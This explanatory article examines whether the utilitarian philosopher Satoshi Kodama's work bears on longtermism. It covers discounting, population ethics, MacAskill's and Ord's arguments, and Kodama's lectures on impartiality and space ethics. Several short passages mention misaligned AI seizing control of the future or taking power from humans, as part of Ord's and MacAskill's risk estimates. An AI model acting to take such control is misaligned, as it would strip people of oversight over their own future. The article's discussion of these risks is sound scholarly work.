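# Satoshi Kodama on future generations, longtermism and global catastrophic risk

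## Who is Satoshi Kodama, and what do longtermists claim?

Satoshi Kodama is a philosopher at Kyoto University who works on utilitarianism and on the ethics of medicine, public health and disasters. Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its best-known defenders are the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who developed it at Oxford. No title on Kodama's publication list mentions longtermism or existential risk, but utilitarianism, Kodama's main subject, is the moral theory longtermists have drawn on most.

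### Kodama's post and books

According to Kyoto University's staff page *Kodama, Satoshi*, Kodama taught medical ethics at the University of Tokyo, moved to Kyoto as associate professor in 2012, and has been professor in the Graduate School of Letters since April 2022. The page lists Kodama's fields as normative ethics (the study of what makes acts right or wrong), utilitarianism, intuitionism, bioethics and political philosophy. Intuitionists hold that people can grasp some moral principles directly, without working them out from consequences. Much of Kodama's historical research is about the dispute between intuitionists and utilitarians in British and American ethics.

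Kodama's main books are all in Japanese. The first two were *Utility and Intuition* (2010), a history of that quarrel, and a short *Introduction to Utilitarianism* (2012). *Practical Ethics* followed in 2020 and a book on the ethics of Covid-19 in 2022. *The Ethics of Prevention* (2023) is named after Kodama's term for the study of moral questions common to preventing accidents, disease, crime and disasters. Kodama also co-translated Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, a utilitarian's case for giving to the world's poor.

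### Why utilitarians need a view about people not yet born

Utilitarianism is the view that the right act or policy is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. But it is not obvious who "everyone" includes. Suppose a city is considering a sea wall that will stand for two hundred years. Most of the people it would protect do not exist yet, and whether the wall is worth its cost may depend on whether they are counted. A utilitarian must decide whether when people live affects how much their well-being counts, and whether it is a gain when additional happy people come to exist.

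Most utilitarians accept temporal impartiality, the principle that when someone lives does not change how much their well-being counts. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gives the example of a child who suffers a hundred years from now. He expects most people, if pressed, to agree that this suffering matters just as much as a child's suffering at any other time. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called the impartial standpoint "the point of view of the universe", and temporal impartiality extends that standpoint to time.

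Economists, by contrast, commonly discount future benefits, reducing their value by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. Part of that reduction arises because money is more useful earlier, not least because later generations will probably be richer. Ord accepts this part. The dispute is over the "pure" rate of time preference, which makes well-being count for less merely because it comes later. At a pure rate r, well-being t years away has the weight 1/(1 + r)^t. If r is 1 per cent, the life of a child born three years after a sibling counts for about 3 per cent less than the sibling's, which Ord thinks would strike most people as crazy. A life a thousand years away counts for about 1/21,000 of a life today. A life in the year 11,000 likewise counts for about 1/21,000 of a life in the year 10,000, although hardly anyone feels that the two dates differ in importance.

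The main motive for adopting such a rate is that impartiality between generations demands so much. Southan reports, in a *Summary* of work by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, that in economists' models without the rate, every generation ought to save between 50 and 97.5 per cent of its net income for its successors. Southan adds that a principled justification for pure discounting is hard to find, and that the rate would have to give future goods implausibly little value before the demands became moderate. Unwelcome demands are some evidence that a theory is wrong, but they are weak evidence that people matter less because they are born later.

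Utilitarians disagree more deeply about whether adding happy people makes an outcome better. According to the total view, it does, because an outcome is better the larger its sum of well-being. Suppose a village has 100 people, each with a well-being of 10, for a sum of 1,000. Adding 50 newcomers with a well-being of 8 each raises the sum to 1,400. On the total view, the larger village is better, even though none of the original villagers has gained anything and the average has fallen. On the main rival view, only people who exist anyway count, so creating the newcomers is no improvement, because nobody misses out if they never exist.

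This disagreement has its largest consequences in the case of human extinction. Ord imagines that everyone alive today disappears painlessly at the end of a natural life and no one comes after them. On the rival view, it is hard to identify anyone this harms. On the total view, the loss includes every good life that would have followed, and it could be far greater than the loss from any disaster in history.

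Both views have problems. The total view ranks a trillion people with a well-being of 1 (a sum of 1,000 billion) above ten billion people with a well-being of 90 (a sum of 900 billion), which the British philosopher Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Prospect's *The philosophical necessity of long-term thinking* (2022) recounts another of Parfit's observations, which is a problem for the rival view. Even the slightest delay in conception produces a different child, so a large policy changes who exists a century or two later. If a country chooses dirty energy, the people who later breathe the bad air would never have lived under the clean policy. They are therefore not people who "exist anyway", which makes it hard to explain, on the rival view, what is wrong with polluting their world.

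### MacAskill's case, premise by premise

MacAskill summarizes the case for longtermism in *What We Owe The Future* (2022): future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better.

The first claim rests on an analogy with distance. Peter Singer argued that a stranger's suffering is just as real when it happens on the other side of the world, and, as Prospect explains, MacAskill applies the same reasoning to time. People in the far future will feel pain and joy as real as ours. The argument can work without full temporal impartiality. If future people count for something, and the discount is not too steep, their numbers can make up for the discount.

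Those numbers are based on the lifespan of a typical mammalian species, about a million years. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, which leaves 700,000. If each person lives 70 years, that is enough time for 10,000 successive populations, and with eight billion people in each, 80 trillion people are yet to come. Next Big Idea Club's *Why You Should Care About Future People* cites this figure from MacAskill. The philosopher Julian Baggini notes in *Save the Children's Children*, a review of MacAskill's book, that even if the population fell to a tenth of its present size, 99.5 per cent of human life would still lie ahead. Ord treats a million years as closer to a lower bound, since the Earth should stay habitable for complex life for another 500 million years or more.

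Longtermists assume only that humanity could last this long, not that it will. Utilitarians weight each possible outcome by its probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of 80 trillion future people counts as an expected 800 billion, a hundred times the number alive now. This reasoning becomes less comfortable as the probabilities shrink and the populations grow. In the extreme version, a tiny chance of extinction outweighs everything else because the future might hold 10^30 people. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that this version had always seemed "a bit like a trick", even though the faulty step is hard to find.

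The third premise is about what people now alive can do. MacAskill judges a proposed change by its significance (how much better it makes the world while it lasts), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (whether it would have happened anyway). Baggini illustrates contingency by noting that the shift to renewable power is almost inevitable, so a campaigner can only speed it up, whereas a lost rainforest might have survived if someone had fought for it. MacAskill is most concerned with changes that could last indefinitely, such as extinction or "value lock-in", in which one set of moral principles becomes fixed for good, perhaps with the help of advanced AI. He compares the present to molten glass that people can still shape. Because our own values may be mistaken, as those of slave-owning societies were, he wants to protect moral exploration and debate instead of any particular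 moral code.

This last premise has the least evidence behind it, because nobody can check whether an action taken today improves the world in ten thousand years. The conclusion also requires that the good we can do for the far future be large and likely enough to rank beside the good we can do for people alive now, a comparison the three sentences leave out. Someone could therefore accept every premise and still think that distributing malaria nets should take priority.

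### Ord on existential risk

Ord defends the third premise against the objection that, if economic growth continues, people in the future should be richer and more powerful than we are, and better placed to look after themselves, so we need not do it for them. He replies that some losses are irrevocable, and that no later generation can repair an extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020) he therefore defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in MichaelA, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*). The definition covers extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia.

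Global catastrophic risk is a wider notion that covers any risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would recover. One definition that Ord mentions requires a single disaster to kill at least a tenth of the world's population. The Black Death may have done so. Yet even in Europe, where it killed a quarter to a half of the population, civilisation did not collapse, and Ord does not think the plague posed an existential risk.

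Ord's book also offers personal estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, as they stood in 2020:

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as lasting dystopia or nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
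| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

"Unaligned" AI, which roughly means AI whose goals conflict with human values, accounts for more than half of the total. The estimates are Ord's own informed judgements, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA finds even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. MichaelA also points out that the AI figure is ambiguous. Ord focuses on a system that seizes control of the future, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power, and he doesn't make clear whether the 1 in 10 includes them.

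Ord also gives reasons for caring about these risks that don't depend on adding up future happiness, so a person who rejects the total view can accept any of them. An existential catastrophe would, in almost any realistic form, be terrible for the people living through it. It would break what Edmund Burke described as a partnership between the generations, in which each inherits a world from its ancestors and owes it to its heirs. Ord also criticises humanity for behaving like a reckless adolescent, and suggests that humanity may be the only intelligent life in the universe.

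### What Ord and MacAskill have argued since

Ord returned to the estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk given in February 2024. Ord thought that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the picture was mixed for pandemics and AI. On AI, Ord considered the race between the largest technology companies bad news and the sudden interest of governments good news. Ord saw the shift from game-playing agents to language models as good in some ways and bad in others. Ord gave no new numbers, remarking that none of the old ones had changed very much.

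Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives a median date of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific progress. The 80 per cent range runs from 3 to 100 years, and Ord advises planning for all of it. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (July 2026), Ord supported a moratorium on superintelligence. Ord reckons that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths without counting future generations, so the argument does not depend on concern for the distant future.

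MacAskill now focuses somewhat less on extinction than he once did. He is a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, and in early 2026 he published several papers on the character of AI systems and preparation for advanced AI (Forethought, *William MacAskill*). His essay series *Better Futures* argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives could be about as valuable as ensuring survival, according to Brobin's *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* (2026). In an undated comment on the Effective Altruism Forum (profile *William MacAskill*), he adds that humanity survives in most scenarios where AI takes power from humans, so AI safety is chiefly about who guides the future. However, he does not want anyone to aim for one particular utopia because, as he said in a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, fixing today's best guesses in place could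 preserve errors that nobody can yet see.

### The objection from special relationships

Baggini objects that longtermism requires people to become "more like gods than human beings" by demanding equal concern for everyone who will ever live. Even if all lives have equal value, he argues, it does not follow that each of us must treat them all equally. He thinks a parent would be a monster for believing that other children had less right to love, but also for giving their own child no more care than any other. MacAskill grants that special relationships matter but denies that they change the argument's conclusion, and Baggini objects that MacAskill devotes only a single page to this denial.

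MacAskill's reply has more in its favour than that page suggests. Most people who put their families first still accept some duty to strangers abroad, and Prospect asks why strangers in the future should be different. The future is also so large that, on Mogensen's analysis as Southan reports it, our own interests would come out ahead only if we counted our lives as worth a hundred million times a future life. Ordinary favouritism towards friends and family is nowhere near that strong.

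Baggini could answer that a duty to one's child shouldn't be weighed against benefits to others, and that no number of distant people can override it. If that is right, the objection is a serious problem for "strong longtermism", the thesis, defended by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. It is a much smaller problem for the claim that the long term is *a* key priority, because a parent can put their own child first and still want governments to spend far more on preventing engineered pandemics.

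## Has Kodama written about future generations, existential risk or advanced AI?

Kodama does not appear to have published a work devoted to any of these subjects. Kyoto University's English list of Kodama's papers, talks and books, updated in December 2025, includes no titles that mention longtermism, existential risk, MacAskill or Ord, and none about superintelligence or AI as a threat to humanity. The Japanese version, Kyoto University's *児玉 聡* (January 2026), lists the same papers and talks. Because these lists give only titles, any of Kodama's books could still contain a passage on future people. The evidence about Kodama's arguments comes mainly from a 2022 conference abstract, not from the full text of the books and articles.

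In that abstract, Kodama's closest remark to the subject is about climate change. Kodama thinks the claim that humanity must improve morally to deal with a problem of that size deserves to be taken seriously. The remark does not concern extinction or the far future, but the reasoning behind it is relevant to a difficulty that longtermists also face, which is how far people can care about those outside their own group.

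### Moral progress and climate change

Kodama gave a talk on moral progress to the Philosophical Association of Japan in May 2022 and developed it into *The Idea of Moral Progress* (2023), a nine-page paper in the association's journal. The abstract is in the association's symposium booklet, *道徳的進歩（moral progress）とは何か、それはいかにして可能なのか* (2022), whose title means "What is moral progress, and how is it possible?"

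Kodama begins by observing that sensible people no longer talk about progress, as if their silence were itself a sign of moral progress. Newspapers report advances in science and medicine but hardly ever in morality. Kodama calls this the decline of "progress talk" and sorts views on moral progress into three positions.

People who think humanity is progressing can point to the psychologist Steven Pinker's evidence that violence has fallen, or to Singer's account of how moral concern has spread to more beings. Kodama adds that societies have rightly come to treat conduct such as sexual harassment as a moral matter, and have rightly stopped treating homosexuality as one. Kodama does not mention future people, though they would be an obvious group to include next.

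Others believe morals are getting worse. Kodama cites a 1953 survey by a teacher at Nagasaki University, in which about 70 per cent of respondents, some 3,400 people, thought morality in their home area was declining, and about 20 per cent thought it was improving. Several of those who saw a decline complained that pupils no longer respected their teachers. Kodama knows of no comparable survey today, but expects that some people would cite continuing wars, human rights abuses and social division as evidence of decline.

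Sceptics reject both answers because they deny that anyone can rank one society's morals above another's. Some are cultural relativists, and some think moral questions have no right answers. Others remember how often people have justified oppression in the name of progress. Kodama thinks it important to examine this scepticism properly before deciding whether the silence about progress is justified.

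MacAskill's answer to value lock-in relies on the hope that continued debate will lead to better values. That hope makes no sense if nobody can compare the values of different periods. Kodama concludes that philosophers should seriously discuss the possibility of moral progress while watching for the dangers of such talk. His conclusion is compatible with MacAskill's hope, though Kodama does not apply it to the far future.

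The remark about climate change comes from a separate discussion of evolution. Japanese sports fans like to say that a star player is still "evolving", which Kodama sees as a remnant of the Victorian belief, associated with Herbert Spencer, that evolution moves towards something better. In modern biology, evolution is only adaptation to an environment. Evolution may still limit moral progress. According to a view called evoconservatism, natural selection has left people mostly selfish, with a limited altruism that favours their own group, and morality cannot advance far beyond what that nature allows.

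Kodama lists several replies. Singer thinks people can overcome these limits by reasoning. Institutions can also help, as markets do when they turn the pursuit of private gain into a public benefit. The philosopher Julian Savulescu and others make a more radical proposal, moral enhancement, which means altering human nature so that people behave better. Kodama sets aside whether this is feasible but takes seriously the premise that people must progress morally to tackle "huge problems" such as climate change.

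Here Kodama cautiously endorses a claim about motivation. He describes climate change as a problem that people face now, and does not count its future victims or discuss whether it could end civilisation. Even Ord thinks climate change is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe within a century. A person can therefore think the problem is enormous without having a view about extinction.

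A reader could take the argument further than Kodama does. If evolution has made people partial to their own group, people born a thousand years from now should be among the hardest to care about, because they cannot return a favour or protest. The market remedy would not work for them, because they cannot buy anything yet. People today would have to rely mostly on reasoning to take them into account, unless governments created institutions to represent them.

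The symposium booklet's discussion of future generations is by the economist Reiko Goto, not Kodama. Goto argues that, on a narrowly economic idea of rationality, Parfit's observation about large policies leads to a paradox: future generations would not want their ancestors to have chosen the policy that left a better environment, because they themselves would then never have been born. Kodama's abstract does not address this problem.

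### Other works that touch on people not yet born

The most suggestive title on Kodama's list is that of a 2015 essay, 「二十二世紀への提言」 ("Proposals for the twenty-second century"), subtitled "from the standpoint of bioethics". The title alone does not establish what Kodama proposed. The twenty-second century is also close by longtermist standards. A child born in 2015 would be about 85 when that century begins, whereas MacAskill's argument concerns hundreds of thousands of years.

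In 2013 Tomohide Ibuki and Kodama published a critical analysis of whether parents have a duty to have the best child possible. It concerned preimplantation genetic diagnosis, in which doctors test embryos before placing one in the womb. If a couple has two embryos and knowingly chooses the one that will develop a serious disease, the resulting child could not have been born healthy, because the healthy embryo would have become someone else. It is therefore hard to say that the couple harmed the child. Parfit found the same difficulty in environmental policy. However, a view about what parents owe a child does not settle whether humanity should survive for a million years.

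Kodama also has a connection through health economics. From 2011 to 2015 he took part in a project on the fair allocation of health care, led by Kojiro Shimozuma at Ritsumeikan University, with discount rates among its keywords. Health economists commonly discount later benefits, which Ord criticises when the only reason is the passage of time. It is unclear from a keyword in a colleague's project whether Kodama accepts such discounting, which usually concerns patients within a few decades, not distant generations.

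Several of Kodama's talks are about justice in an ageing society, including one in 2022 on whether distinctions by age are discriminatory. Justice between the generations is a pressing question in Japan, but here it concerns old and young people who are alive at the same time and can argue with each other and vote.

### The gap in *Introduction to Utilitarianism*

Satoshi Eguchi, a philosopher at Kyoto Women's University, compared Kodama's 2012 introduction to utilitarianism with a list of the standard objections to the theory shortly after the book appeared. In *児玉聡『功利主義入門』へのコメント* (2012) ("Comments on Satoshi Kodama's *Introduction to Utilitarianism*"), Eguchi warmly recommends the book but notes that Kodama does not discuss whether utilitarians should increase total or average happiness, which Eguchi considers a fairly large problem for anyone thinking about bioethics, population or the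 environment.

It is also a large problem for longtermism. In the example of the growing village, the newcomers make things better on the total view but worse on the average view, because average well-being falls from 10 to about 9.3. The difference between the views grows with the length of the future. If 80 trillion more people lived exactly as well as people do today, the total would be about ten thousand times larger, but the average would not change. A utilitarian who holds the average view could still want future people to live well, but would see no gain in having more people at the same level of well-being.

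The omission is weak evidence of what Kodama believes, because the book is a short introduction for beginners and many such books leave out population ethics. Kodama may have discussed the question in the later *Practical Ethics* or elsewhere. But given the omission, Kodama's defense of utilitarianism is not enough reason to attribute the total view to Kodama.

Eguchi makes a second criticism that bears on the 2022 talk. In the book, Kodama considers what psychologists have learned about the emotional basis of moral judgement and then looks for ways to motivate people to help others. Eguchi finds it strange that a utilitarian would use psychology to bring people into line with the theory instead of asking whether the theory needs to change. The same question arises about moral enhancement. If concern for very distant people goes against human nature, one response is to change people, and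 another is to doubt that morality demands so much. Kodama considers the first response in the abstract, and evoconservatives would prefer the second.

### The translation of Singer

In June 2014 Kodama and Ryoko Ishikawa published a Japanese translation of Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save*. The Japanese subtitle is about what readers can do immediately to end world poverty, so the beneficiaries are people alive now. Singer also wrote *The Most Good You Can Do* (listed in Singer, 2022) and is one of the best-known supporters of effective altruism, the project of using evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible.

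The translation connects Kodama to Singer's reasoning about distant strangers, which MacAskill starts from and extends to people in the future. But a reader can accept Singer's conclusion without extending it that way, and translators often work on books they only partly agree with.

### Kodama's part in research on AI

No paper, talk or book on Kodama's list has AI in its title, but the list includes two publicly funded projects on AI, both led by other researchers.

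| Project | Leader | Dates | Some of the listed keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics in AI | Ryuichi Ida, Shiga University | July 2020 to March 2025 | medical data, diagnosis, consent, responsibility, human dignity, risk |
| Ethical and legal foundations for responsible digital platform providers | Megumu Yokono, Waseda University | April 2025 to March 2028 | data ethics, AI ethics, privacy, protection of personal information |

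These keywords concern the ethics of how hospitals and companies use AI. A researcher in the first project might ask who is responsible when a diagnostic program misses a tumour, or whether patients must consent before a company trains a program on their scans. "Risk" is among the keywords, but next to medical devices and personal data it more likely refers to risks to patients than to the survival of humanity. The project descriptions show no sign of concern about losing control of more powerful systems, though a researcher could work on medical AI and also worry about that.

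The projects are also better evidence about Kodama's colleagues than about Kodama. *児玉 聡*, Kodama's entry in Japan's national grant database, KAKEN, lists only philosophy, ethics and closely related areas as fields in which Kodama has led projects. It lists the category that funded the work on AI and bioethics, "a new phase of our advanced science and technology society", among those in which Kodama only took part. The platform project runs until 2028, so Kodama may yet publish something from it.

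### Japanese philosophers who do discuss these questions

Japanese scholars have written about future generations for decades. One of them, Makoto Usami, edited a 2019 textbook on justice with Kodama and two others. Usami published *将来世代・自我・共同体* (Usami 2004) ("Future generations, the self and community") in a journal issue on fairness between generations. Usami starts from the point that environmental policies need a justification, because they compel people who never agreed to them and taxpayers bear the cost. Yet the harm they prevent can last a very long time. Radioactive waste, for example, endangers health for tens of thousands of years.

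Usami surveys more than thirty years of attempts at that justification and examines two from the 1990s in detail. One appeals to a responsibility to value and extend what past generations achieved, much like Burke's partnership between the generations. The other treats people alive now and people in the relatively near future as members of a single community. Neither depends on adding up happiness, so both avoid the dispute over the total view. From a longtermist's standpoint, the second is limited because a community that includes only the near future gives no reason to care about people a million years away. According to Kodama's list, Kodama wrote three chapters of the 2019 textbook, on happiness and justice, the death penalty, and health care.

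Effective altruism also has defenders in Japan who do not rely on utilitarianism. Takeshita and Shimizu argue in *効果的利他主義は道徳的義務なのか?* ("Is effective altruism a moral duty?") that other forms of consequentialism can justify it, as can Kant's ethics, in which duties do not rest on the amount of good an act produces. Supporting effective altruism and being a utilitarian are therefore separate matters, and Kodama's utilitarianism does not by itself show that he has joined the movement or accepted its longtermist wing.

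Shin'ichiro Inaba of Meiji Gakuin University directly addresses the survival of humanity in *世代間倫理の論じ方* (Inaba) ("How to discuss ethics between generations"). Inaba recalls largely doubting, in an earlier book, that a stable, liberal society on Earth would have any reason to settle in space. Inaba thought machines would be better suited to exploring or mining other worlds, since people would have to alter their bodies to live there, and that building colonies would be a far more expensive response to environmental damage than ordinary conservation. Inaba later allowed one possible exception: people might leave Earth to escape a society that uses communication networks to control them, because messages take time to cross great distances. If Inaba's doubts are right, the largest populations in longtermist calculations become less likely, although a million years of human life on Earth would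 remain possible. Kodama also spoke about the ethics of space in a February 2022 lecture.

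## Does Kodama's case for impartiality lead to longtermism?

Kodama's case for impartiality does not lead to longtermism on its own. He encourages people to see their own good as one part of a much larger whole, and he presents a way of thinking on which a million deaths are a million times as bad as one. Longtermists need further claims, chiefly about people who do not exist yet. Henry Sidgwick, from whom Kodama takes the ideal of impartiality, accepted two of those claims. Kodama neither repeats nor rejects them in his lectures on utilitarianism and on space.

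### The lecture on space ethics

On 6 February 2022 Kodama gave a lecture called 「彼方から見た宇宙倫理学」 ("Space ethics seen from a distance") at a symposium on whether humanity can settle in space. The slides are in Kyoto University's *第15回宇宙ユニットシンポジウム「人類は宇宙に移住できるのか？」*.

Kodama begins with what space ethicists can learn from bioethics. Bioethicists drew up general principles, such as respect for autonomy and the avoidance of harm, partly in response to unethical research on patients. Kodama asks whether space ethicists could write theirs before any bad practice occurs. The question is even more pressing for a disaster that nobody would survive to learn from, but Kodama is discussing crewed missions to places such as Mars here.

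He also quotes Kureha, an editor of a 2018 Japanese volume on space ethics, who doubts whether such missions deserve public money and provisionally concludes that a moral justification is very hard to find. Kodama comments that medical research is easier to justify because health is useful to everyone, although basic research and work on rare diseases face the same difficulty as spaceflight.

The second half of the lecture is about impartiality. Kodama starts from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral thinking develops from self-interest, through the conventions of one's society, to a universal standpoint. He connects that standpoint with utilitarianism and quotes Sidgwick's statement of it. Sidgwick wrote that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe, so a rational being has a duty to pursue the good as a whole, as far as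 their efforts can achieve it.

Kodama asks why anyone must take up this standpoint and how anyone can reach it. He then lists three ways to reach it: studying as much philosophy as Bertrand Russell, becoming as good at calculation as Bill Gates, or travelling into space.

### Russell, Gates and the astronauts

Russell believed that philosophical contemplation teaches people to see their own desires as tiny fragments of the world, and so widens what they can care about. Kodama also quotes Russell's *The Conquest of Happiness* (1930), in which the happy person feels like a citizen of the universe, does not feel truly separate from their descendants, and is therefore untroubled by death. Descendants come up nowhere else in the Kyoto University slides. Russell is explaining how a person can face death calmly, not arguing that future people's interests count equally.

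The slide on Gates is closer to the longtermists' reasoning. Kodama notes that the Gates Foundation works on malaria and dysentery, preventable diseases that kill many people every year, and not only on diseases such as AIDS that attract media attention. He takes from a 2008 article by Sellers two tests for choosing where to give, neither of which depends on empathy: which problem affects the most people, and which problems others have neglected. He then quotes the journalist Clive Thompson, who wrote that most people become indifferent when they see large numbers, whereas Gates does the moral arithmetic. If one avoidable death is bad, a million are "a million times as bad". Kodama uses Thompson's description of Gates to illustrate one route to the impartial standpoint.

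A longtermist could apply both tests to human extinction. Extinction would affect everyone alive, and if future people count, no other problem would affect so many. But the tests do not determine whether future people count. Kodama's examples are diseases that are killing people now, and someone who cares only about present people could use the same tests to choose between those diseases.

The last route is space travel. Some astronauts report an "overview effect", a lasting change of outlook after seeing the whole Earth as a small and fragile ball. Kodama quotes several of them from Takashi Tachibana's 1983 book 『宇宙からの帰還』 ("Return from Space"). Looking down, Don Eisele of Apollo 7 found it absurd that people were killing each other over territory and ideology. Jim Irwin of Apollo 15 thought astronauts had a duty to share their new vision, because otherwise humanity would fail to steer "Spaceship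 Earth" and perish. Irwin's warning is the only explicit reference to human extinction in Kodama's slides, and Kodama does not comment on it there. The overview effect also extends concern across space more obviously than across time, since the people an astronaut looks down on are all alive now.

Another Kyoto philosopher, Tetsuji Iseda, came closer to discussing existential risk in the lecture just before Kodama's. According to the Kyoto University slides, Iseda granted that an asteroid could devastate the Earth, but saw no sign that this would happen soon and doubted that a colony on Mars would solve the problem. Kodama concluded only that the point of view of the universe "may" help our ethical thinking.

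### Kodama's version of utilitarianism

The lecture on space doesn't explain why anyone must be impartial. Ten years earlier, Eguchi had complained of a similar gap in *Introduction to Utilitarianism*. In the book, a student called J-mi reads Jeremy Bentham, notices that she and her friends seek pleasure and avoid pain, and concludes that living ethically means making people as happy as she can. She then wonders what to say to someone who has no interest in ethics and asks why they should pursue everyone's happiness instead of their own. She answers that good laws can make such people behave. Eguchi objects that this explains how a legislator can manage them but gives them no reason to care.

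Eguchi suggests two arguments that Kodama could have used. One, from Peter Singer, is that people want their own happiness and morality applies universally, so everyone's happiness ought to increase. The other is that because we have a duty to treat people impartially, each person's happiness deserves equal weight. Either would strengthen Kodama's case, and a longtermist could extend either to future people, since a person born in 2300 will also want to be happy.

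Kodama (2011) explained utilitarianism in more detail in a lecture on moral dilemmas at the University of Tokyo. He said utilitarians judge acts by their consequences, judge consequences by people's well-being, add up that well-being, and count everyone impartially. Most of the lecture is about how far impartiality should go.

The main example comes from William Godwin, a radical philosopher of the 1790s. A building is on fire, and a rescuer can save either Archbishop Fénelon, who is about to write a book that will benefit many readers, or a chambermaid who is the rescuer's mother. Godwin argued for saving Fénelon, because the word "my" has no magic that could overturn impartial justice. Kodama gives a modern version, in which J. K. Rowling is planning *Harry Potter* in a café and the waiter is the rescuer's brother. The scholar Samuel Parr replied to Godwin that "my" has always mattered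 a great deal to people's feelings and their duties.

Godwin later softened his view. He accepted that parents should look after their own children, whom they know best and can help most, but only as far as this serves the general good. He still condemned a father who would let millions die to spare his child a moment's pain. Kodama connects this with the two-level theory of the philosopher R. M. Hare. According to this theory, people should follow ordinary rules in everyday life, such as keeping promises and caring for their families. When the rules conflict, or when people need new ones, they should reason as utilitarians. Kodama concedes in his notes that utilitarians become evasive about how to balance the two levels.

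Under two-level utilitarianism, people would need to weigh the distant future impartially only when setting policy, not in everyday life. This would make longtermism easier to live with and answer much of Baggini's complaint. Kodama does not draw this conclusion. His examples are a burning building, a runaway tram and a man who wants his kidneys to go to his relatives after his death.

### How bad are a million deaths?

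Impartiality and adding up lives are separate ideas, although the slide on Gates puts them close together. Suppose a lifeboat can reach either one drowning swimmer or five. A captain who tosses a coin gives all six the same chance of rescue, and could fairly claim to have treated them as equals. In *Each Counts for One*, Muñoz (2024) argues that the premise that each person counts for one implies neither that more people count for more nor that they don't. A well-known argument for saving the five is that one life balances another, and the remaining four tip the scales. Muñoz replies that this argument assumes not only equality but also that an extra person must break a tie.

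Kodama's 2011 list treats adding up well-being and counting everyone impartially as separate items, so he does not conflate the two. Utilitarians still need to defend the addition, however. One objection is that suffering does not add up because nobody experiences the sum. If five people each break a leg, no one feels the pain of five broken legs. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate ethics*, replies that this confuses how a harm feels with how bad it is. Each broken leg is bad for someone, and a rescuer who could prevent all five without any personal loss has reason to care about each of them. Parfit accepts that people may favour themselves or their friends, but he denies that an uninvolved rescuer may ignore the numbers.

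Kodama published a peer-reviewed paper on this subject in 2009. Judging by its English title and subtitle, listed in Kyoto University's *Researchers Information System*, the paper considers how much worse it is for a million people to die than for one, and what recent work in moral psychology means for utilitarians. The title does not reveal Kodama's answer. If people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of deaths, that could mean either that utilitarians are wrong to multiply the badness of one death by the number of people who die, or that human feelings are a poor guide to large disasters. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, likewise ask whether conflicts between utilitarianism and our intuitions reveal a problem with the theory or with the intuitions.

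There is some evidence that Kodama doubts intuitions when they conflict with utilitarianism. According to Eguchi, the seventh chapter of the 2012 book answers the intuitionists' objections with a counterattack based on findings from neuroscience. In the 2011 lecture, Kodama quotes Singer's remark that our grandparents' prejudices are far easier to spot than our own, then asks students to re-examine their intuitions. He adds that utilitarians keep making counter-intuitive claims, and ends with the Socratic advice to follow the argument wherever it leads. Someone with that attitude could hardly dismiss longtermism just because it sounds strange.

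### Parfit's comparison of two wars

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compares peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. He expects most people to think that the greater difference is between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater.

With eight billion people alive, the 99 per cent war would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would kill the remaining 80 million too. By the arithmetic that Thompson attributes to Gates, the step from peace to the 99 per cent war is therefore 99 times as bad as the step from that war to extinction. Gates's method thus supports the majority view rather than Parfit's.

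Correcting people's indifference to large numbers makes little difference here. Suppose, for illustration, that someone's concern grows only with the square root of the number of deaths, so that a million deaths trouble them a thousand times as much as one. The last 80 million deaths would then account for about half of one per cent of their concern about extinction. If they counted every death equally, the share would rise to only one per cent. Parfit's conclusion depends instead on the future lives that extinction would prevent.

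On the total view, extinction also removes all of those lives. MacAskill estimates that 80 trillion people would live in the future if humanity lasted as long as a typical mammal species, which is a million for each of the 80 million survivors. Even if the survivors had only a one-in-a-hundred chance of such a future, killing them would eliminate about a hundred times as many expected lives as the 99 per cent war.

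However, the 99 per cent war could itself reduce humanity's chance of a long future. If that chance is 50 per cent in peacetime and 20 per cent after the war, the war reduces the expected number of future lives by 24 trillion, and killing the survivors reduces it by another 16 trillion. Parfit's ranking then fails, even on the total view. It holds only if the chance after the war is more than about half the peacetime chance. In either case, the future lives at stake far outnumber the people killed.

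### What longtermists need besides impartiality

Temporal impartiality is the easiest step from Kodama's position toward longtermism. If it does not matter whose happiness is at stake, it is hard to see why it should matter when they live. Sidgwick took this step in *The Methods of Ethics*, which Kodama quotes. Sidgwick thought that when someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness from a universal point of view, and that utilitarians must care about posterity as much as about their contemporaries. The only exception he made was for uncertainty, since we are less sure how our actions will affect later people and whether those people will exist.

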